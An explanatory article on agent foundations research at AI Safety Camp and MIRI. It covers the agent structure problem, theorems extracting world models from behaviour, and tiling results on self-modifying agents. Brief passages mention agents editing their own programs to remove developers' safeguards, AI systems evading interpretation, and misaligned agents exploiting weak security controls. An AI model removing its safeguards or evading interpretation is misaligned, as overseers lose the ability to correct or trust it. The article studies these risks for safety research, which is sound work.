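# Agent foundations problems proposed for AI Safety Camp's ninth and tenth editions

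## The camp's calls, the seven proposals and MIRI's withdrawal

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that uses conceptual analysis and mathematics to study what agents, goals and optimisation are. Its researchers hope that clear answers will help make advanced AI safe. AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which volunteers spend about three months on a project proposed by the person who leads it. The camp hosted seven agent foundations projects across its ninth edition (January to April 2024) and its tenth (January to April 2025). Between the two editions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that had made agent foundations its focus in 2013, closed its agent foundations team.

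A policy is any system that receives observations and returns actions, whether or not it is internally an agent. A household thermostat is a policy because it receives temperature readings and returns a command to turn the heating on or off. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A more complex kind records how fast the house warms up on cold mornings and starts the boiler at 5:40 so that the kitchen is warm by seven. This second kind has a world model, an internal representation that it uses to predict what its actions will lead to. People talk as if both thermostats want a warm kitchen, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether either does. The question matters little for a thermostat, but it matters more for an AI system that can plan around its operators. Deconfusion is work that aims to replace a muddled concept, such as "want"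 here, with one clear enough to reason about.

### How a proposal becomes a project

AI Safety Camp opened its ninth edition by inviting people with some research experience to apply as project leads. The call was posted on 13 September 2023, according to GreaterWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, an index of forum posts. A project lead (the calls also use "research lead") proposes the project, picks the team and guides the work. One year of a PhD, an earlier safety programme or an internship at a safety organisation was enough to qualify, and other experience could count too.

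Draft proposals were due on 6 October. The organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, commented on them and promised everyone who applied on time at least one call to discuss the proposal. They judged only the refined version, due on 3 November, and published the accepted projects a week later. Volunteers then applied to join particular projects, and the project leads interviewed applicants and chose their own teams before Christmas. Work ran from mid-January to the end of April 2024.

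The organisers used four criteria to decide whether to accept a refined proposal. The first was its theory of impact, an account of how success would make the world safer. The second was the plan and whether a remote team could carry it out in three months, if necessary by narrowing an ambitious aim. The third was downside risk, and the organisers said they would refuse any project they thought would enhance AI capabilities more than safety. The fourth was the lead's skills, commitment and available time. The tenth edition kept all four criteria.

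The limits on time and capabilities especially affect agent foundations. The ninth edition asked for at least five hours a week, or about 75 hours per person over the fifteen weeks, which is very little time to prove a new theorem. One lead proposed to write down the algorithms of intelligence, which would advance capabilities as well as safety if it succeeded. The organisers accepted that lead's projects in both editions, so they evidently did not think the capabilities test ruled out such work.

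For the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp raised the minimum commitment for leads to ten hours a week, and an organiser told prospective team members that they would also have to commit to at least ten. The ninth edition had $99,000 left for stipends, which the organisers expected to cover $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per lead. The organisers worked unpaid because they had frozen salary money that came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Leads in the tenth edition could again apply for $1,500, while the organisers warned that they might have stipends only for team members from lower-income countries.

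When the ninth edition ended, Linsefors counted 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition until then. Linsefors also called individual feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck in the system. Two people were commenting on proposals about everything from copyright litigation to decision theory, so the quality of a proposal must have depended mostly on its lead.

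### The seven proposals

The organisers issued no list of agent foundations problems. Their ninth call divided the camp into two areas: restricting the development of uncontrollable AI, and "everything else". In the tenth, they listed deconfusion research among the kinds of work they welcomed, along with pausing AI development and aligning AI. They gave applicants who wanted ideas for stopping harmful AI a link and an organiser's address. For other projects, they had no source to recommend and told applicants to take inspiration wherever they found it.

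The heading "Agent Foundations" comes from AI Safety Camp's lists of accepted projects. It covers four of the 29 projects published in November 2023 and three of those published in October 2024. These seven are the questions that six people wanted to work on and persuaded the organisers to accept. Nobody ranked them as the field's most important open problems.

| Edition | Project | Lead | Question |
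|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | High actuation spaces | Sahil | What holds in general for minds and other systems in which changing things is very cheap and fast, but not free or instantaneous? |
| Ninth | Does sufficient optimization imply agent structure? | Alex Altair | If a system reliably achieves a goal in a wide range of environments, can one prove that it has agent-like parts inside, such as a world model and a planning process? |
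| Ninth | Discovering agents in raw bytestreams | Paul Bricman | Can a program find the agents in a raw stream of bytes without any hint of what they are like? |
| Ninth | The science algorithm | Johannes C. Mayer | Can people write down the algorithms of intelligence explicitly, as they can a sorting algorithm, instead of leaving a training process to search for them? |
| Tenth | Understanding Trust | Abram Demski | When will an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, preserve properties such as those that make it safe? |
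| Tenth | Understand Intelligence | Johannes C. Mayer | Which algorithms infer world models good enough for efficient prediction and planning, and can people design them so that the whole system stays open to reasoning? |
| Tenth | Applications of Factored Space Models | Matthias G. Mayer | What can a theory of independence that also copes with deterministic relationships do for the study of agents, interventions and efficient inference? |

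Johannes C. Mayer and Matthias G. Mayer are different people. MIRI's influence runs through the list. Demski had worked there, and Matthias Mayer's project builds on a framework that Scott Garrabrant, of the same MIRI team, introduced under the name of finite factored sets. Sahil, for the ninth edition, looked for collaborators who combined strong agreement with MIRI's views on alignment and subtle disagreement with them. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.)

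### MIRI changes course

MIRI had changed direction several times before. According to its January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 it concentrated on building communities concerned with existential risk, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its focus. By 2017 it had moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, which Nate Soares, one of its leaders, judged in December 2020 to have "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, but by 2024 the field had not been its main focus for about seven years.

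In the January 2024 update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad public, and research. The first two were likely to take priority over research. Bourgon argued that technical understanding of how to align such systems fell vastly short of what the task would probably require, and that MIRI's own work had not closed the gap. Time also looked short, since the median answer in an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers put artificial general intelligence nine years away.

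Political events had gone better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Heads of leading AI companies signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Senate majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking attendees, including Bourgon, for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. Someone could accept that comparison and still think highly of agent foundations.

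Bourgon wrote in the update that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still described the institute as supporting various technical programmes, though these ranked below its new top priority of public communication and policy change. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that the institute should draw on its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks that regulators could use.

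MIRI announced the closure of its agent foundations team in its newsletter of 14 June 2024. The team's members, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic, as AI capabilities advanced, about this type of work yielding significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or offering fiscal sponsorship, in which MIRI would have handled the money of a self-governing group with its own restricted funds. It decided against both, but praised the team's "stellar work".

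A shortage of money does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI (2024) reported at the end of the year that it had not held or needed a formal fundraiser since 2019. It projected spending $5.6 million in 2024, within the range of the previous five years, and $6.5 to $7 million in 2025 as it hired for communications and technical governance.

Demski gave a personal account of the decision on 8 August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had spent much of the year's research time first on the decision process and then on grant and job applications. None of these had yet secured funding, and Demski had opened a Patreon account for small donors. People inside and outside MIRI had advised continuing roughly the same research, and Demski planned to do so, believing that confusion about concepts such as human values is still the bottleneck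 to progress in AI safety. MIRI had kept much of its work secret, but Demski had come to think that secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from feedback, and hoped to work in the open from then on.

### The argument over continuing

One reader of the June newsletter challenged the core of MIRI's strategy, writing that a pause in AI development is useful because people can use the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for a pause should want the relevant theory worked out. Another had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research might prove critical and should be ready for a period when AI systems could speed it up. After talking with the team, that reader decided not to publish the letter, having concluded that the researchers would do better in their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agendas, than in one "not hopeful about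 their work".

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the institute remained open to alignment projects that looked valuable with or without a pause. He considered the existence of agent foundations research a net good, but said MIRI's leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations" to keep paying for it. The newsletter had given a different reason, lack of time. That counts against slow research only if no halt comes, and MIRI was working for a halt. Low hope in the research would count against it either way, but MIRI did not explain in the newsletter what the leadership had hoped the team would find and no longer expected. One reader asked for a postmortem, which would have been the natural place to explain this.

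The ninth edition's four agent foundations projects cannot have been attempts to fill the gap MIRI left. Their leads had finished their proposals by 3 November 2023, two months before MIRI published its update, and the projects ended two months before the team left. (MIRI dates the shift itself to 2023, but the public learned of it in January 2024.) *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, 2024) asked for new leads for the tenth edition on 23 August 2024, fifteen days after Demski's post. By late October the list of accepted projects included Demski's research programme, which MIRI had stopped funding.

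### Where the research went

No single institution has replaced the team. In June 2024 the reader who had drafted the open letter was helping the team's members find fiscal sponsorship, and expected an umbrella organisation for individual researchers because the members had not settled on a leader or a common agenda. Altair has his own research group, Dovetail. MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, included work on the theory of agency under Richard Ngo in its summer 2025 projects. One project proposed mathematical foundations for a "scale-free" theory of intelligent agency. Agent foundations was also a topic of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that AI Safety Tracker listed for August 2026 in Berkeley, with more than a hundred researchers.

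The camp has gone on hosting work of this kind. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists agent foundations among the areas of the eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026. The closest match among the 27 projects that AI Safety Camp presented is a group of four whose common purpose was to formalise concepts important to alignment:

- Sahil, with Demski and TJ as co-leads, proposed to examine the claim that AI will go on struggling to have "integrity" even as it grows more intelligent. Groundless (2025), Sahil's group, gives this project the title *AI 2037*.
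- Matt Farr proposed to sharpen the argument that AI systems may come to evade interpretation, for example by designing new architectures that people find harder to read.
- Sean Herrington wanted to find a minimal set of assumptions from which human extinction by AI would follow.
- Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris planned to study how misaligned AI agents and weak security controls make each other worse.

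None of the four proposed a theorem in the way Altair had. They come closer to analysing particular dangers than the seven earlier projects did, and the last would fit equally well under computer security.

The camp's own finances have always been precarious. In January 2024, during the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp announced that it would not run a tenth without funding. By April, donors had given just enough to pay Linsefors and Ellen for one more edition. For the twelfth edition, the camp estimated basic costs at up to $126,000 and sought up to $180,000 to plan further ahead, which it thought especially useful for research agendas pursued at the camp year after year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, agreed to match donations until the end of March 2026.

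By comparison, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025. In its fundraiser at the end of that year, MIRI described a communications team and a governance team, and said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. When a donor asked there which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded, one employee, giving a personal opinion, put the agent foundations team first and called it "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency.

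## Whether competent behaviour implies an agent inside

On 23 August 2019 Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. (The date comes from LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts on the subject.) He wanted to know whether a system that reliably brings about a particular outcome in many different circumstances must contain a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define these terms so that the claim was both true and useful, but thought that trying would help show what the terms should mean. Researchers now call this the agent structure problem, and Altair's project for the ninth edition tried to formulate it mathematically.

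A program's behaviour is the output it returns for each input, and its structure is how it arrives at that output. Tyler Tracy, who worked on Altair's team, illustrated the difference with two ways of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger ones, and does the same to each part. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those before it. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody could tell from the list alone which one produced it.

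The difference matters in situations where a system hasn't been tested. Alfred Harwood, another member of the team, gave an example in a discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). Two AI systems perform equally well in training, but one computes the best action while the other looks it up in a stored table. They will behave differently as soon as they receive an input that isn't in the table. A system with a world model and a goal might also find new ways to reach the goal in unfamiliar conditions, including ways its developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

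### What would count as an answer

Wentworth (2022) stated the question more precisely in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The goal is to prove that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. This would be a selection theorem, a proof that whatever passes a given performance test must have a given kind of internal structure. Thomas Kwa, who had put together an earlier statement of the problem, offered $5,000 for a precise version with a proof.

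Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that accepts problems from a fairly broad range and returns plans for solving them. Apart from random noise, it must exchange only these problems and plans with the rest of the system. The world model should have a similar boundary, taking in observations and answering queries from the search process, but Wentworth didn't specify what the queries would look like.

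Wentworth also warned that results showing only behavioural equivalence would earn no credit, because they establish that a system acts as if it had a model without showing what is inside it. The mathematics had to allow for hidden state too, since nothing in everyday life observes its whole environment.

One reader of the post doubted that the parts need to be separate, and described a program that starts with some plan and repeatedly samples a batch of possible world models. It scores each model against the evidence and adjusts the plan slightly for each one, in proportion to its score. This program should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first forms beliefs and then plans, but it never stores an overall picture of the world. The reader conceded that it would generally need more computation. A theorem may therefore have to include limits on a system's resources as well as conditions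 on its performance.

### Altair's formalism

Altair's version includes such a limit. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, takes agent structure to consist of a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. The formalism has two halves, a policy and an environment, which exchange actions and observations. The environment has a state s from a set S, and the policy has a memory state m from a set M. Observations and actions are single binary digits. At each step:

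1. The environment sends the policy an observation, o = obs(s).
2. The policy updates its memory to Φ_π(m, o).
3. The policy applies a function, act, to its new memory and returns the resulting action, a.
4. The environment moves to the state Φ_env(s, a), and the cycle repeats.

Altair runs each policy in every member of a class of environments, ENV. The number perf(π, t) measures how well policy π has done across the whole class by time t. Altair left its definition open but thought expected utility the most natural choice. A filter then keeps the policies that score at least r and whose descriptions are no longer than n:

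POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

The limit n must be long enough to admit at least one real agent, or nothing competent would survive. Altair also replaces the threshold r with δ, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal, because raising r without end would eventually eliminate every policy. Finally, struct(π) is a number between 0 and 1 for how agent-like the policy is inside, with 1 for an ideal agent and presumably 0 for a look-up table. The aim is to find a function ε such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

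struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Anyone who knew how long an AI system had run, how far it fell short of the ideal and how many parameters it had could then calculate the least agent structure it must contain. The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1. Altair hoped that ε would approach 0 as the running time grew and the performance gap closed, which is an argument from an idealised limit of the kind that Sahil, another of the edition's leads, distrusts. (The post has δ going to infinity. That must be a slip, since δ measures distance from the ideal.)

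Mazes show why the class of environments has to be varied. A policy that follows the left-hand wall will solve every maze without loops, even though it has no map and compares no routes. Testing it on mazes with loops would be enough to show this, because it can circle a free-standing block of wall forever if it starts beside one.

A look-up table can list the right action for every sequence of observations that might occur, so variety does not exclude it, but length does. With two-valued observations there are 2^t possible sequences after t steps. A table for 20 steps therefore needs 2 + 4 + ... + 2^20 = 2,097,150 rows, and one for 40 steps needs more than two trillion. Alex's Notes, a reader's notes on an AI textbook, give the general formula and the textbook's figure for chess, 10^150 entries, compared with fewer than 10^80 atoms in the known universe. A program that works out its actions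 can stay the same length however long it runs, so whatever the value of n, complete tables are excluded once t is large enough. They are not excluded when t is small, because three steps take only 14 rows and a table of that size may well be shorter than any agent.

Some tables contain regularities that a shorter program could exploit, and that program might pass the filter. Altair's idea is that the policy's structure is whatever makes the shortening possible, though it may not be the structure of an agent.

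### What the team of six clarified

The team found no theorem. Altair wrote that the project was too short to produce one. He also declined to call the idea a conjecture, because a conjecture must be definitely true or false, and he had specified only the kinds of inputs and outputs that functions such as perf and struct should have. He would have been equally excited by a disproof.

The team did clarify which terms need definitions and which easy counterexamples a theorem must exclude. The hardest term to define is struct, as Tracy's account of program structure shows. A programmer can write insertion sort with nested loops or with a function that calls itself. The code looks different, but Tracy would call both insertion sort, so the structure can't lie in the text of the program. Tracy suggested translating every sorting program into a formal language that contains exactly one quicksort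 and one insertion sort. The translation might be impossible to compute, or it might make the result circular if its rules simply labelled as quicksort anything with the outward features of quicksort.

Tracy had more success with simple tests. A table for adding two numbers of up to ten digits needs about 10^20 entries, so a short program that adds them correctly can't be a table. In another test, one button raises a number, another lowers it, and the two swap roles between runs. A policy of reasonable size that always brings the number to the same target must remember which button does what. But once it has learned this, it can follow a simple rule without planning, so passing the test is evidence only of memory.

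A reader objected that behaviour can't establish what is inside a system without assumptions about its internals. For example, a button that turns on a current might close a circuit directly, or it might signal a computer by radio to close it. Tracy largely agreed, but had a hunch that running time, program size and tests in many environments would together narrow the possibilities enough to be useful. By the end of the camp, Altair hoped to measure the distance between two algorithms in bits, using algorithmic information theory, which studies the lengths of the shortest programs that produce given outputs.

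### Dovetail's results on tables

*Agent structure problem*, from Altair's research group Dovetail, continues the work and explains why it matters in practice. If the idea is mostly true, developers could use a system's outward performance, such as its score in training, to put a lower bound on how agentic it is. If it is false, some reliably capable systems are not agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That depends on how much of the danger comes from agent structure, since a system that reliably pushed the world towards a bad outcome would do harm whatever was inside it.

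Harwood, by then on a fellowship run by Altair, calculated how short a look-up table can be. Suppose a black box has answered 1,000 inputs correctly, and the inputs and outputs are all different strings. A table would then need 2,000 distinct entries. Even the most efficient code needs about 11 bits for each entry, or roughly 21,900 bits in total. If the program in the box is shorter than that, it is not a table. Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem, and it works only if someone knows the program's length. Readers raised hybrid cases, such as a program that takes the last digit of a number and looks up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood replied that such a program is more than a table because it has captured something real about the function.

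*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a later proof from Dovetail's fellowship, shows that a sufficiently robust policy must contain loops. The proof assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads its input. It measures robustness by how fast a policy's total performance grows as the environment grows. A lookup table eventually runs out of rows and falls back on a default action, so in the long run it is no more robust than a policy that always takes that action. A policy more robust than all such constant policies must therefore choose at least two actions on infinitely many inputs each. A machine with finitely many states can do this only by revisiting some of them, so it must contain loops that lead to each of those actions. The fellow who wrote the proof interprets the loops as a sign that the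 policy exploits a pattern in its inputs, but adds that this is still far from making it an agent.

### Extracting a world model from behaviour

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved more ambitious theorems about world models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. The environment is a network of variables that influence one another. The agent observes some of them and makes a single decision. Its expected utility must be within δ of the best possible after every change in a large set. The set includes fixing any variable at a value, shifting it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt also assume that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine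 the utility.

For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. A researcher can extract the model by mixing different changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent switches decisions. If δ is zero, the model is exact. For small δ, the bound on the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the researcher may miss some weak causal links. A doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who still decides well without trial and error, must know roughly how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. But the theorem covers agents that judge a situation without steering it, whereas Wentworth's premise is about steering.

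Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and accepts goals consisting of up to n sub-goals in sequence. It achieves each goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. For n greater than 1, anyone who can query the policy can estimate P with an error of at most

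√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it might have to choose between "at most k successes" and "more than k successes" before trying an action 100 times. If the action succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It switches when k is near 30, which reveals the action's probability of success.

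If P is one half, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 allows an estimate within about 0.075. An agent that does only a tenth as well as an optimal one allows the same accuracy at n = 901. At a depth of 1 there is no guarantee, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent with purely immediate goals need not have learned the probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

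Neither theorem meets Wentworth's condition. Both recover the model from the agent's choices alone, so they cannot distinguish two systems that make the same choices. The procedure would extract a world model even from a table that listed the right action for every history and goal. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan. Their theorem also excludes hidden state, which Wentworth required.

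The theorems are still stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often quote as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. A controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the 1970 theorem. But an agent that satisfies the DeepMind assumptions must have acquired detailed information about how its environment works, though it remains open what form that information takes.

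Dovetail has since relaxed some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to environments with hidden state and to policies that choose at random, though the random case requires δ to be below one half. This removes the objection about hidden state, but the proof still uses only the agent's choices.

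An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume at the start that every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal for one reward function then provides exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. There are m^n such policies, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits of information about an environment that takes 1,900 independent probabilities to describe. A table listing one action for each state needs exactly the same number of bits, so Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model.

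Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to a claim about the inside, because the theorem concerns memory. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory is identical after both will bet the same way after both, and so must do badly after at least one. Nayebi proves that the agent's average loss, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is at least

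q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

Here q is how often the memory confuses such a pair in the tests, and γ is how far the probabilities are from even. If the right bet wins 75 per cent of the time and q is one tenth, the loss is at least 3.3 per cent. This quantifies the reasoning behind Tracy's two buttons. The result still allows for a table, since a table with a separate row for every history never confuses two histories, and it does not require a search process.

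Altair's formalism excludes tables by limiting the length of the policy. None of these world-model theorems includes such a limit, and adding one would be a natural next step. Even then, someone would have to prove that the world model is a distinct part of the system and that a search process uses it.

### Finding agents in raw data

Altair's formalism starts with a policy already separated from its environment. Paul Bricman's project in the same edition was about how to find the agent in the first place, given only a stream of bytes.

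Bricman started from *Discovering Agents* (2022), a DeepMind paper that defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if demand changed. The thermostat with a fixed rule fails a simple version of this test, but the one that learns how fast a house warms up passes, because it will start the heating earlier after someone fits a weaker boiler.

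The paper bases three algorithms on the definition. Researchers first experiment on a system by changing its variables and its mechanisms, which are the rules by which each variable depends on others. The first algorithm uses the results to draw a mechanised causal graph, which shows how the variables and mechanisms respond to one another. The second uses this graph to identify which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the utilities that the decisions serve. The third converts the second's output back into a mechanised causal graph.

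All this requires someone to supply the variables. A recording of a computer's memory isn't divided into temperatures and boiler settings, and Bricman wanted to drop that requirement. Doing so is hard, and if researchers have only a recording, they can't experiment on the system either.

Bricman planned two papers. The first was to cover measures of complexity and sophistication. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. Sophistication counts only the part of that program that captures regularities, not the part that records noise. A random string is complex but not sophisticated, and a string of zeros is neither. These measures don't need a list of variables, which is presumably why they appealed to the project. The second paper was to test whether a program could recover trained agents from gym environments,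 which are standard simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. The researchers could check the program's answer because they would already know which agent it was meant to find. Neither paper seems to have appeared, and the project has no other known output.

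## What an agent keeps when it changes itself

An agent with a world model can include itself in that model. If it can also edit its own program, its developers' safeguards will last only as long as the agent has no reason to remove them. Abram Demski's project for the tenth edition, Understanding Trust, looked for conditions under which an agent never has such a reason.

In AI Safety Camp's call, a predecessor decides whether to modify a successor, which is usually the same agent at a later time. A property tiles if, when both have it, the predecessor will not make a change that removes it. The name comes from floor tiles, which repeat across a surface. Demski and Garrabrant explained in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of the world it acts on can't take its later self for granted, because that later self is also part of its environment.

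Demski had three aims. The first was to find out when AI systems will want to preserve safety features as they rewrite themselves or build other systems. The second was to find out when people can justifiably trust an AI system, treating the humans as predecessor and the AI as successor. The third was to test whether decision theories, the rules by which agents choose actions, recommend switching to a different theory. A theory that does is in some sense inconsistent, and most existing theories fail this test. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his description of the project, Demski called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, and said he knew of no one else still working on it.

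### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal theory, T, that the action is safe. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations and find proofs that the predecessor hasn't thought of. It knows only that the successor will act when T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove, for every possible action:

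if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem blocks this. The theorem applies to any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. If T proved this conditional for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The predecessor could approve only actions that T already proves safe, and the successor's checking of those actions would not help.

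The predecessor can, however, approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and T3 adds it about T2. An agent in T3 can approve a successor in T2, which can approve one in T1, which can approve one in T0. The agent in T0 can't prove that whatever T0 proves is true, and it has no weaker theory to hand over to, so the line ends after three handovers. Starting in T100 would allow a hundred handovers, but each successor could prove less than its predecessor.

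There were ways around this from the start. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, credits them with two constructions of endless chains in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The reply itself suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of its source code off limits. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) returned to the older idea of proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. The agent then never has to infer "true" from "provable" inside T. Somebody still has to believe that what T proves is true, but that could be the people who chose T.

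When a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* asked how important the obstacle was, Demski answered that he had lost interest in the logical approach. Results based on probability seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions seemed much less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a proof for every action.

The same reader wondered why the theory had to cover full self-modification when developers could keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become powerful. Demski replied that if people don't understand an algorithm, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement.

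### Trust by expected value

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no positive tiling result. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some positive results in *Understanding Trust*, though they call them "mathematical sketches". Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport were on the camp team, and the paper is dated 11 March, two months into the project.

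Its agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Suppose that Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that considers only its prospects after seeing heads will refuse, because paying would just lose it $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so that agent would have rewired itself in advance to pay if it could. A UDT agent has no reason to rewire itself because it already pays.

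The simplest theorem is about a version of UDT that chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that rewards depend on what the agent does and not on how it comes to do it. In such an environment, a robot that solders its own circuits to force a later action does no better than one that pretends to solder and takes the same action anyway. For every policy with self-modification there is an equally good one without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem needs some such assumption because an unfair environment could give lower rewards to agents that don't modify themselves.

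Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this theorem, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and has no later decision to trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for more under the name of the Vingean principle: the predecessor must be able to trust the successor without predicting what it will do. The paper therefore turns to Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time:

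π*(o) = argmax_a E(u | π*(o) = a)

Here o is the observation, a is an action and u is utility. The agent calculates the expectation from the beliefs it had before observing anything.

This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability p, the expected payoff is 5p dollars for red and 10(1 − p) dollars for green, so it presses red whenever p is above two thirds. Such an agent has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the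 agent's own action. The theorem follows almost immediately, but they call this premise "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Their main theorem replaces it with narrower ones. Imagine an agent that could spend the morning soldering a link that will force it to lock the laboratory in the evening. The proof goes as follows:

1. Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder and then locking up anyway. This is fairness applied to single actions.
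2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening action.
3. If the agent picks its evening action by looking for its half of the best combination, it expects to do at least as well as that combination. The paper calls this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also half of the best combination.
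5. The agent is certain that it will choose the evening action that looks best on its own, because it knows its own decision rule. So some ordinary morning action is worth at least as much as soldering.

The proof also requires that each modification fix exactly one other action and never force a further modification. The agent never has to know what it will do in the evening, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

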